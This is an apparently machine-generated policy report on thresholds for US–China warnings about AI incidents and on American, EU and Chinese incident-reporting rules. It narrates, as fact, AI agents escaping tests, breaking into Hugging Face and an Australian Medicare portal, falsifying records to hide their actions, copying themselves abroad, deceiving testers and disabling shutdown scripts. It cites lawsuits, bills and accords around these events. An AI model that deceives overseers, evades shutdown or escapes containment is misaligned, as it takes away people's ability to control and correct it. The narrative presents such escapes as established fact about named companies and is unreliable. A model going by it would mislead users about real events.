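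Suppose a developer finds that an agent has copied itself to an unknown server abroad. If engineers may never regain control of that copy, the first estimate for control is 1, even if they shut it down an hour later. The method borrows from environmental economics the idea that it is better to keep options open when damage may be permanent and better information is on its way. A government that plays down an incident too early may lose its only chance to contain it.

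A worst-case estimate sent between Washington and Beijing could itself cause alarm. A message that an American agent "may have permanently escaped control" inside a Chinese network might lead Chinese commanders to disconnect systems or prepare to retaliate. The sender could avoid some of this alarm by sending a warning on suspicion alone but reporting only what it knows, such as the server address, the time and whether engineers have stopped the agent. It could send corrections later.

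The proposals also disagree about whether intent should affect the threshold. Gomez and colleagues leave intent out because investigators can rarely establish it at the start, and because the health regulations apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. Elmgren and Koh exclude clearly hostile acts by states. For example, GTG-1002, the espionage campaign that Anthropic attributed to Chinese state-backed hackers, would meet Gomez and colleagues' criteria for escalation, but Elmgren and Koh would keep it off the channel.

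Elmgren and Koh's exclusion is realistic for a line to the suspected attacker, but it can apply only once attribution is clear. If officials also kept intrusions of unknown origin off the line, they would lose the use of it in exactly the cases where a question might prevent a mistake.

### Borders, armed forces and stolen models

The two countries could limit warnings to incidents that affect the other country, or they could include accidents at home and in third countries. Tom's Hardware suggests that the system might carry warnings about rogue AI detected anywhere in the world. Such warnings would help if an AI agent were still spreading. The case for an urgent warning is weak if a developer has already contained an accident at home. The other country might learn about a fault that its own models share, but the sender would expose a failure that threatened nobody abroad.

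Proposals differ on how to handle military systems. Sun would keep U.S.–China discussion of them to general principles for now, and Elmgren and Koh would place the channel in civilian agencies, which they expect to be less exposed to political disputes. Godek and Elmgren would give military and civilian incidents separate groups. Gomez and colleagues recommend against excluding any field, so that severe incidents stay visible. When they tested a military exclusion on the reported Israeli use of AI to choose targets, it immediately ruled out the case.

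Much of this disagreement goes away if the threshold distinguishes an incident's source from its target. The two militaries could handle their own malfunctioning drones through the crisis arrangement they have promised to conclude. If a civilian agent strays into a military network, the warning should still go over the AI channel, because the developer has the logs and the victim has good reason to suspect an attack. A threshold that excluded anything "military" would exclude that incident too.

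Model theft is the hardest kind of incident to include. Elmgren and Koh would include the theft of a powerful model by non-state actors, and Gomez and colleagues treat such a theft as grounds for immediate escalation. But in the first days a developer may not know whether the thief was working for Beijing. A Brookings article, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, treats an agenda that includes model theft as more than the next phase of talks can reasonably deliver. The governments could instead wait to warn each other until a stolen model was publicly available or criminals were using it. A warning at that point would give the other side little information it could exploit, and defenders in both countries could still prepare.

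### Too many warnings, or too late

If the threshold is low, officials could soon receive too many warnings. OpenAI alone has told more than 100 organisations around the world about security incidents involving its agents. If a tenth of those had been in China, one developer would have generated at least ten warnings under Triolo's test. With other American developers and Chinese ones included, officials could receive several messages a week, most of them about minor intrusions. After a few months, the person on duty might be slow to respond to an important one.

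Each message also reveals information to the other government. The policy memo proposes that governments share a description of the model, the nature of the failure, its containment status and its effects. An intelligence agency that collected a year of such reports could work out which developers had the most capable agents and which weaknesses those developers kept finding. Even the number of reports would be informative. Developers would therefore have good reason to interpret a low threshold as narrowly as they could.

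A high threshold avoids most of this, but it may delay the warning until it is too late to prevent harm. Suppose an agent enters a Chinese hospital's network on Monday and disables its equipment on Thursday. Under Triolo's test, Washington would warn Beijing as soon as it learned of the break-in, perhaps on Tuesday, and the hospital could disconnect the agent. Under Chan's test, the warning might not come until Thursday night, after patients had suffered and Chinese officials had begun to decide who was responsible.

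Separating urgent warnings from routine exchanges would ease the trade-off. In slides included in NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes the continuous exchange of safety knowledge from formal notification of a particular incident. Washington and Beijing could likewise reserve urgent warnings for intrusions that the other side might mistake for an attack, and discuss near misses at regular technical meetings. Elmgren and Koh favour routine exchanges because such exchanges keep the channel working between emergencies.

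Regular meetings could also reveal patterns. Perset and Aranda note that small incidents can add up to a serious one, and Gomez and colleagues propose assessing events together when they share a cause and occur within a set period. Ten minor break-ins through the same flaw might deserve an urgent warning even if none did alone. But the break-ins may involve several developers, each of which sees only its own.

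### A simple rule, tried on four incidents

The rule here uses four yes-or-no questions to illustrate how a threshold would work in practice. Neither government has proposed it.

1. Did the incident cross a border?
2. Did it touch a critical system?
3. Could it look deliberate?
4. Is it still under way?

A government sends a warning if the incident crossed a border and either touched a critical system or could look deliberate. It sends the warning at once if the incident is still under way, and within three days if it is over. None of the best-documented cases of 2026 involved China, so the table applies these rules as if every affected country had this agreement with the United States.

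| Incident | Crossed a border? | Critical system? | Could look deliberate? | Still under way when the developer found out? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | No | Arguable | Yes | No | No warning |
| OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare statistics portal | Yes | Arguable | Yes | No | Warning within three days |
| Agents' posts on a German wiki | Yes | No | Probably not | Unclear | No warning; raise at a regular meeting |
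| Agents on U.S. government websites | Not by OpenAI's agents; unclear for the rest | Arguable | Yes, for the attempted hack | Unclear | No warning; possibly a question |

The rule works best for the Medicare breach. OpenAI had documented it by 12 August. If the company had told the American government that day, Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days before OpenAI's email. Officials would not have had to agree on whether a health statistics portal is critical, because an unknown intruder taking non-public government data could easily look like a spy. But the agent was gone within about an hour, while the flaw it had used stayed open for months, so the question about timing needs to make clear whether an open flaw counts as continuing danger. If it does, the warning should go out at once.

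A more serious weakness is that the border question would produce no warning about Hugging Face, the most dramatic case of the year, because both companies are American. When OpenAI identified its agents, it did not yet know that another agent had already broken into the Medicare portal. The border question could be widened to include incidents that might already have crossed a border or soon could. Hugging Face would then qualify, but so might almost any runaway agent with an internet connection, and there would again be too many messages.

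The wiki case is the kind of incident to raise at the regular meetings. Safety engineers would want to know what messages the agents exchanged on the wiki, but edits to an obscure website are unlikely to look like a military operation, and an urgent call about them would waste the recipient's attention.

In the case of the government websites, the United States was the affected party. If American investigators came to suspect that Chinese agents were involved in the activity that Transluce could not link to OpenAI, they would need to ask Beijing about it rather than warn it. A rule about when to warn therefore needs to be paired with one about when to ask. The threshold for asking can be lower, because asking about an incident reveals less than admitting to one.

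### Would a published threshold help attackers?

If the two governments publish their threshold, an attacker can stay just below it. A criminal group might keep each theft under $200,000, or leave a hospital's network after 55 minutes. Gomez and colleagues considered a similar objection to their own work, that describing gaps in reporting rules could help someone exploit them. They judged the risk low because the rules are already public and exposing the gaps helps regulators close them. That argument is weaker for an agreement between two governments, because they could keep its terms secret.

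A better reply is that a group that leaves after 55 minutes to stay below the threshold does less harm than it could have done and gains little. The threshold affects only what one government tells another, so the hospital's own defences and the local police work as before. A government planning an attack gains nothing, since it would not have reported its own operation under any threshold.

An attacker could still split a large campaign into many small intrusions to stay below the threshold. The governments can make this harder by counting related intrusions together and by allowing reports of less serious events. They could also publish the general categories and keep the exact numbers confidential.

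Keeping the whole threshold secret would do more damage than publishing it. Engineers at every major developer in both countries would need to know the threshold to apply it, so it would probably leak. Until then, outsiders could not tell whether a government that stayed silent was keeping its promise.

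## What must American AI companies report, and to whom?

As of early December 2026, no federal law or rule requires an American AI developer to tell the federal government that one of its models has broken into someone else's computers. California already requires developers to report some incidents, but not most accidents that injure nobody. New York's reporting requirement takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's should follow by 2028. The European Union gives the same developers only a few days to report serious cyber incidents, so EU officials could learn of an accident in the United States before the federal government does.

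### Federal law

In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that told the Commerce Department to collect reports from developers of models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, or individual calculations. Illinois's law uses the same threshold, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Developers had to describe their training plans, how they protected their models' parameters, and the results of safety tests, but the order set no deadline for reporting an accident. Commerce proposed quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The repeal left the federal government with less information about what companies were building, but it did not change incident reporting, which had never been required.

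The closest federal requirement covers cyberattacks in general. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) requires companies in sectors such as energy, health and information technology to report a substantial cyber incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened. This duty applies only once CISA issues a final rule. The agency missed its October 2025 deadline and moved its target to May 2026.

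Even with a final rule, CIRCIA would require reports from the organisation that suffers an incident, rather than the developer whose AI caused it. Hugging Face might have had to report the break-in, but OpenAI would not have had to report that its own agents were responsible, unless they had also seriously damaged OpenAI's systems. Victims also cannot report incidents they don't notice, and most of the known victims in 2026 did not notice. The rule requiring listed companies such as Google and Meta to tell investors about material cyber incidents has a similar limit, because it concerns harm to the company's own systems and data.

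On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the companies committed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. None of these commitments would require a company to tell the federal government about a break-in. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

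Federal officials therefore depend on what companies choose to tell them, what victims report, and what investigators can obtain later. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a reporting bill in the summer and said in his announcement that the country had "no clear and formal mechanism" for learning of AI failures, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*.

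### California: fifteen days, if someone is hurt

California's law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained or begun training a model above the 10²⁶ threshold. They must report a "critical safety incident", which is any of the following:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's parameters, alters them or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
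- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

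Only SB 53's clause on deception can apply before anyone is harmed. If a foreign intelligence service copied the parameters of OpenAI's best hacking model, OpenAI would not have to report the theft until it led to someone's injury or death. If an AI agent moved through a power grid's systems for a week but switched nothing off, its developer would not have to report the incident as a loss of control.

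California requires AI developers to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If a developer discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must report the risk within 24 hours to an authority appropriate to the incident, such as the police. The 15-day deadline is long by the standards of computer security. An agent can enter a network and leave within an hour, as happened at Australia's Medicare statistics portal.

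The developer files a short report giving the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a plain description, and whether the model was being used internally. Members of the public can also file reports, so a victim or an outside researcher could alert the state before the developer does. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. State officials may pass them to the federal government after weighing the risk to trade secrets and security, but they don't have to.

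A large developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty clause does not mention them. For OpenAI or Google, $1 million is trivial, and the embarrassment of a lawsuit is probably the stronger deterrent.

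SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state summaries, normally every three months, of how they assess catastrophic risk from models they use internally. It bars companies from punishing employees who work on these risks for taking serious concerns to a federal authority. Anthropic disclosed its fourth incident of 2026 only after one of its researchers had resigned over safety, so this protection could matter as much as the formal duty to report.

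### New York and Illinois: less time, a similar definition

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 with a much broader reporting test than California's. A developer would have had to report a model acting on its own without a user's request, or the theft or escape of its parameters, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt.

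That version never took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and she signed the amended law on 27 March 2026. The amended law closely tracks California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and it appears to use California's narrower definition. The changes made compliance easier for companies working in both states, but they removed a test that would have fit the accidents that followed within months.

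New York did keep a shorter deadline. Hochul's signing memo, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces, gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after they have "made or reached the determination" that one has occurred. So a company that took a month to decide whether an event qualified, about as long as OpenAI waited to report the Medicare breach, could still claim to have met the 72-hour deadline.

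Reports in New York will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator. They must contain the same four items as California's reports, according to IRMI, a risk and insurance publisher. The attorney general enforces the law, and private citizens cannot sue under it. Hochul's office announced fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, a tenth of what the legislature had first approved.

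Illinois's SB 315, which became law in 2026, counts its reporting deadline from a better starting point. A developer has 72 hours from when it knows enough to form a "reasonable belief" that such an incident has happened, according to McDermott, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer must report to both the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It is less clear when the reporting duty takes effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2028 for the core duties as a group, while Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* gives that date for the safety frameworks that large developers must publish, so the reporting duty may begin sooner. New York and Illinois probably keep the reports confidential much as California does,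 since both modeled their laws on California's.

These laws may also cover foreign companies. Crowell & Moring reads the three states' laws as covering effectively any major frontier developer in the world whose models people in those states can use. A Chinese developer with a large enough model and customers in Illinois might then have to file a report with the state. Illinois would probably struggle to collect a fine from a company with no office or assets in the United States.

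### Why Brussels might hear first

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe, including American companies, to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, gives a developer two days to make a first report if its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Each deadline runs from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement.

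Meta refused to sign the code. It still has to report without undue delay, but it can argue about how long that is. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That is much more than any penalty in the American state laws. The Act also protects the confidentiality of what companies submit.

The European duty also has gaps. The Act defines a serious incident mainly by actual harm, so a lawyer could argue that a break-in with no lasting damage doesn't qualify, despite the code's provisions on cyber breaches. The duty also applies only to models that a company places on the European market, but accidents in testing often involve models that nobody outside the company can use yet.

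The table also includes the two most relevant bills in Congress, the FRONTIER Act and Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, because they show what a federal reporting duty might look like.

| Regime | What a developer must report | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal law | Nothing specific to AI incidents | None | None | None |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Theft or loss of control causing injury; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if life is at risk | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority if life is at risk | Up to $1 million per violation |
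| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Apparently as in California | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 (by 2028) | Much as in California | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours if life is at risk | Attorney general and emergency management agency; a suitable authority if life is at risk | Attorney general enforces |
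| EU AI Act and code (in force) | Serious incidents, including serious cyber breaches under the code | 2 to 15 days under the code | European Commission's AI Office | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Theft or loss of control, with or without injury; catastrophic harm; some deception | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours if life is at risk | Commerce Department; police if life is at risk | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
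| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Attempts to evade control or gain unauthorized access; theft; dangerous capabilities; near misses | 7 days from reasonable belief; sooner if harm is imminent | Commerce Department | Up to $2 million per day |

### Would these rules have caught Hugging Face and Medicare?

Nobody was injured when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only California's clause on deception could have required a report. The agents tried to hide their actions by falsifying records, but the clause requires deception aimed at the developer, so misleading Hugging Face would not be enough. The exception for tests probably wouldn't have excused OpenAI, because the test was designed to measure the ability to attack software, not to make models deceive their developer. The clause would also have applied only if OpenAI concluded that the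 episode showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk". A cautious lawyer might have advised OpenAI to file a report, but the company had several arguments that it didn't have to.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, copies California's list of reportable incidents but omits the words about death and injury, so companies would have to report a loss of control even if it killed or injured no one. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that three of the bill's four reporting triggers require no harm.

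But the bill does not define "loss of control", and the reporting deadline depends on what the phrase means. On 5 July, OpenAI's staff found that agents had taken over one of the company's internal servers. If that gave them reason to believe they had lost control of a model, the 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 8 July, three days before the break-in at Hugging Face. A federal official might then have asked why the tests were resuming. If the 72 hours began only on 20 July, when OpenAI identified its agents as the intruders, the report would have been due on 23 July, two days after the company's public disclosure.

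Moran's bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), describes behaviour instead of using the phrase. A developer would have seven days to report that a model had tried to evade oversight, get around safeguards or obtain unauthorized access to systems. The Hugging Face agents fit that description well. The bill exempts behaviour that arises solely from a test designed to elicit it. No reasonable reading of that exemption would cover a real company's live systems, even though OpenAI had asked the agents to hack, because it had asked them to attack targets inside the test.

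California's law would almost certainly not have required a report in the Medicare case, because there was no injury, no catastrophic harm and no known deception of OpenAI. The federal bills would have required more. The deadlines here are the ones that would have applied if each rule had been in force and the reporting period had begun on the date at the top of the column.

| Rule | Hugging Face (known 20 July) | Medicare portal (documented by 12 August) |
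|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Only if the agents deceived OpenAI itself; 4 August | No |
| New York bill as first passed in 2025 | Probably; 23 July | Arguable; 15 August |
| EU code of practice | Arguable; 25 July | Arguable; 17 August |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes; 23 July, or 8 July on a broad reading | Probably; 15 August |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Yes; 27 July, or 12 July on a broad reading | Yes; 19 August |

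Under either federal bill, the U.S. government would have learned of the Medicare breach at least three weeks before Australia did. But the reporting clauses in both bills, like SB 53, require a developer to inform only its own government, and leave officials to decide whether to tell the victim.

None of these reporting deadlines would have shortened the 54 days that may have passed before OpenAI noticed the breach. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act require large developers to publish and follow a plan for identifying incidents, but each company largely decides how closely to watch its agents. A rule requiring live monitoring of test runs might have helped Australia more than any of these deadlines.

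### California goes to court without its AI law

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. He accused the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, a general statute on business conduct, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities and an order to fix the problem. News accounts of the suit don't mention a claim that OpenAI broke SB 53's reporting rule. Bonta may have had tactical reasons for leaving out such a claim, but the omission fits the view that the rule did not clearly cover what happened.

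The complaint also gives a rare indication of how many more incidents a reporting duty might reveal. It alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents by the time of the suit but had told investigators of more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The incidents were not necessarily successful attacks. If the figures are roughly right, the public knew of about a third of the incidents, and the state learned of the rest by investigating.

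OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified, and that it had been open about its efforts since the break-in. It has a point about being singled out, since Anthropic, Google and Meta had accidents too. Outsiders cannot tell whether any of these companies has filed a report under SB 53, because the reports are confidential. The first public evidence may come in an anonymised summary that the Office of Emergency Services must produce each year from January 2027.

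### The argument over a federal duty

Supporters of a federal duty mostly argue that the government cannot respond to incidents it doesn't know about. Mark Beall, president of the advocacy group AI Policy Network, told the Gladewater Mirror that officials need "a reliable window" into models that develop dangerous abilities, and that Moran's bill would provide one without dictating how companies innovate. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI wants early reports so that leaders can act before incidents grow. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. He also wants a single national standard, which he says would prevent a patchwork of state rules.

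The case for sending AI incident reports beyond state agencies is stronger than its supporters usually suggest when the purpose is to warn China. Emergency managers in Sacramento and bank regulators in New York do not conduct foreign policy, so a report that stops with them is of no use to a diplomat.

The opponents mostly object to AI regulation in general. In September, Trump wrote that strong regulation would drive AI companies into "oblivion and bankruptcy", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress could not rush AI legislation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). When California passed SB 53, the lobbying group Chamber of Progress warned that it could discourage startups, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz thought it could slow innovation and entrench the largest companies, according to Jacobs's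 *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols*. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, called a patchwork of state standards "cataclysmic" and worried about falling behind China.

These are weak objections to incident reporting. Very few startups can afford to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, and a company that can will easily afford to write a one-page account of an accident. The patchwork is limited, since the three states require nearly the same report and differ mainly in its deadline and recipient. SB 53 also lets a developer comply by following an equivalent or stricter federal rule, once the state has approved that rule.

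Better reasons for caution are the number of reports and the risk of spying. If OpenAI had more than 80 incidents that count as losing control, Commerce could receive several reports a month from that company alone, and its staff would need to know which ones mattered. Together, the reports would also describe the weaknesses of America's best models, making the collection a prime target for foreign spies. Both federal bills require Commerce to protect the reports, but federal agencies have lost sensitive files before.

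Companies will also worry that their reports will be used against them. Moran's bill would bar courts from using a report against the company that filed it and stop federal, state and local governments from using it to regulate or punish that company. Officials could still act on the report to prevent harm, and prosecutors could rely on evidence they had found independently. These protections would probably make reports franker, but California could not have built its lawsuit on reports protected in this way. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, state attorneys general could sign up to receive the reports and sue developers that broke the bill's transparency and reporting rules.

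Moran's protection seems the better choice for warning another country, because speed matters more than assigning blame in the first few days. The protection should not cover a company that files late. His bill does allow the government to use a report to enforce the reporting duty.

Either bill could still discourage companies from looking for past incidents. A developer that searches its old records may find incidents it must report, but it can lawfully choose not to search. OpenAI's own search is voluntary. Moran's bill would at least let a company file an incomplete report and add to it later, which would make it easier to report an incident the company doesn't yet fully understand.

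### State laws and the new Congress

The two sponsors of the FRONTIER Act meant it to replace state laws on incident reporting. Section 9 would prohibit states from imposing new incident-reporting duties, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Trump had already signed an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration would need Congress or the courts to override one.

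Overriding the states divides Republicans. Representative Chip Roy of Texas called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. On incident reporting, though, the states would give up little, because the federal definition is broader than California's and the FRONTIER Act's deadline is a fifth as long. They would lose more if Congress later weakened the federal rule or if Commerce did not enforce it.

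The bill went to committee on 23 July. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and possibly a floor vote in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The midterm elections then gave Democrats majorities in both houses from January. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Trahan is now reworking the bill to expand incident reporting and override only less strict state laws, and that she may proceed without Obernolte, who has not accepted the changes. Unless Congress acts in the next few weeks, the current bills will lapse in early January and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

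Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in 2025 that would have the Energy Department collect data on "adverse AI incidents", including losses of control. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, has published a framework that would require developers to report promptly when they lose control of autonomous agents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). More than two dozen House members have formed a caucus that plans to respond to AI malfunctions through its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies. This is a sensible stopgap, but it depends on someone at the company choosing to tell them about the malfunction.

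Support for reporting is now broad enough that a bill could well pass both houses in 2027, but Trump could veto it. Democrats hold at least 259 seats in the incoming House and 56 in the Senate, so even if all of them voted to override him, they would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

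## What must Chinese AI companies report, and to whom?

None of the main Chinese rules clearly requires an AI developer to tell the government that its model has misbehaved. If a Chinese AI agent hacked an American hospital, its developer might have no legal duty to tell the Chinese government. Companies in China must report serious cybersecurity incidents within one to four hours, while California gives AI developers up to 15 days to report most incidents, but the Chinese deadlines apply to harm done to computer networks.

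### One hour, two hours or four

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued national measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents in September 2025, which took effect on 1 November. They apply to "network operators", meaning anyone who owns or manages a network in China or provides services through one, including the country's AI developers. The measures mostly fill in the details of duties companies already had under laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information, according to Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025).

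The deadline depends on whose network is affected, as the CAC explained in its published answers to journalists.

| Network | First report | Onward report, for the two gravest of four grades |
|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure, such as a power grid | Within 1 hour, to the authority that protects that sector and to the police | Within 30 minutes, to the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security |
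| Central Party and government bodies | Within 2 hours, to the body's own cyberspace office | Within 1 hour, to the CAC |
| Everyone else, including most AI developers | Within 4 hours, to the provincial cyberspace office | Within 1 hour, to the CAC |

The CAC should therefore hear of a grave incident at a private AI company within five hours of the company noticing it. The CAC is the office of a Party commission that Xi Jinping chairs, so its officials have a direct route to the top leadership, but the measures set no deadline for them to tell the leadership. The measures also require provinces to pass on only incidents in the two gravest grades, so the CAC might not hear of a lesser incident at a company in Hangzhou or Shenzhen.

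A company can first send a short report with the time, place, type and effects of the incident and what it has done so far. It then has 24 hours to add the likely cause, the suspected attacker and the flaws involved, according to *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, CBL Translations' English version of the measures. This suits AI accidents, because engineers may notice a problem long before they understand it. Operators must also require their outside security and maintenance firms, by contract, to tell them about incidents. Such a clause might have helped in the American accidents that came from tests run by the outside firm Irregular.

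Anyone can report through a national hotline, 12387, or through the associated website, e-mail address, fax number and WeChat services. China's national computer emergency team, CNCERT, runs the website and the e-mail account.

### Does a misbehaving model count?

A reportable incident must harm networks, information systems, or the data and applications in them, and must also have a negative effect on "the nation, society, and economy", in the wording of the law firm DLA Piper (2025). Possible causes include human action, cyberattacks and software defects. A break-in by an AI agent could plausibly count as an attack or a defect, so its cause is unlikely to exempt it from reporting.

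Companies need not report incidents of the lowest grade, so an incident that does little harm could go unreported. An incident reaches the next grade if, for example, it exposes the personal information of more than a million people or causes direct losses above 5 million yuan (about $700,000). A catch-all clause covers other fairly serious effects. If an agent from a Beijing lab took non-public files from a Chinese health statistics portal, much as OpenAI's agent did in Australia, officials could reasonably put the incident in the lowest grade. A company would probably not have to report an agent that escaped from a test and was caught before it damaged anything, either.

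It is also unclear whether the developer must report harm to someone else's network. CBL Translations' version refers to networks, systems or data "maintained by network service providers", which describes the victim better than the developer whose agent broke in. American law on critical infrastructure has the same weakness. If the victim is abroad, there may be no harm to China's own society or economy. A developer must tell the police about a suspected crime, but it could argue that an accident was not a crime.

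The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, does not close these gaps. It raised the maximum fine for failing to meet basic security duties, including the duty to report, to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) when the consequences are especially serious. It also added an article on AI that commits the state to supporting research and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision, but the article gives developers no new duty to report.

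China's measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, come closer because they require companies to report some of what a model does. If a service produces illegal content, its provider must stop it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. The provider must also report users who break the law with the service. But the drafters had chatbots and illegal text in mind. The measures also exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in China. That exemption matters because most of the known break-ins of 2026 happened during training or testing.

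### The AI Safety Governance Framework

Chinese officials know about the danger these rules miss. On 1 September 2026, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance over advanced models that escape test environments and attack real systems, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

Two weeks later a national standards committee, TC260, published a new edition of its guidance on AI risks, prepared under the CAC's direction, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 released"). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes models that broke out of isolation to improve their test scores and got into real outside systems. This very likely refers to the American accidents. The framework also describes models that deceived their testers or disabled the scripts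 meant to shut them down. Its principles include a system of laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control.

The framework does not bind anyone. Wen Yuheng, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, said on the state broadcaster CCTV, in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) ("News 1+1: AI safety governance, upgraded again"), that regulators can still use it as a standard for judging companies. A Chinese company that ignored it would be taking a risk, but could not be fined for missing a reporting deadline that no law had set.

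Such guidance often becomes law later. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, treat the previous edition as a roadmap for future standards. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* ("China's chilling AI risk warning: what should we do?") traces the path from the framework to national standards, then industry rules and finally company practice. The new edition's appendix on agents asks companies to give each agent its own identity, limit its permissions and have a person approve high-risk actions. If developers did this, investigators could trace an intruding agent to its owner much more easily, provided nobody had removed its identity.

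In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy on AI agents that names "operational loss of control" as a risk. According to The Standard, the policy requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour. Developers could do this without telling anyone. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety, which would be the obvious place for a reporting duty.

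| Rule | Does it bind companies? | What they must report |
|---|---|---|
| Incident-reporting measures (2025) | Yes | Cybersecurity incidents above the lowest grade |
| Vulnerability rule (2021) | Yes | Security flaws in their own products |
| Generative AI measures (2023) | Yes, for public services | Illegal content and illegal use |
| Agent policy (2026) | It directs developers to control agents | No reporting duty apparent |
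| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (2026) | No | Nothing it recommends is a legal duty |
| Agent safety standard | Not yet; still a draft | Undecided |

TC260 also issues practice guides, which are advisory too. Huawei and Alibaba Cloud helped write one of them, a January 2026 draft on the security of AI applications.

### Software flaws go to the state first

Since September 2021, a company that learns of a security flaw in its own network product has had two days to report it to the industry ministry. The ministry shares these reports with the police and CNCERT. Anyone else who finds a flaw is encouraged, though not required, to report it to the ministry.

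The rule matters for AI because an agent that breaks into a system often does so through a software flaw, sometimes one that nobody knew about. The rule also forbids giving details of an undisclosed flaw to any foreign organisation except the product's maker. If a Chinese developer found that its agent had got into an American hospital through an unknown flaw in a router, the developer could tell the router's manufacturer, but telling the hospital how the agent got in might break the law. An AI channel would need an exception for such cases, or an official in Beijing with the authority to grant one.

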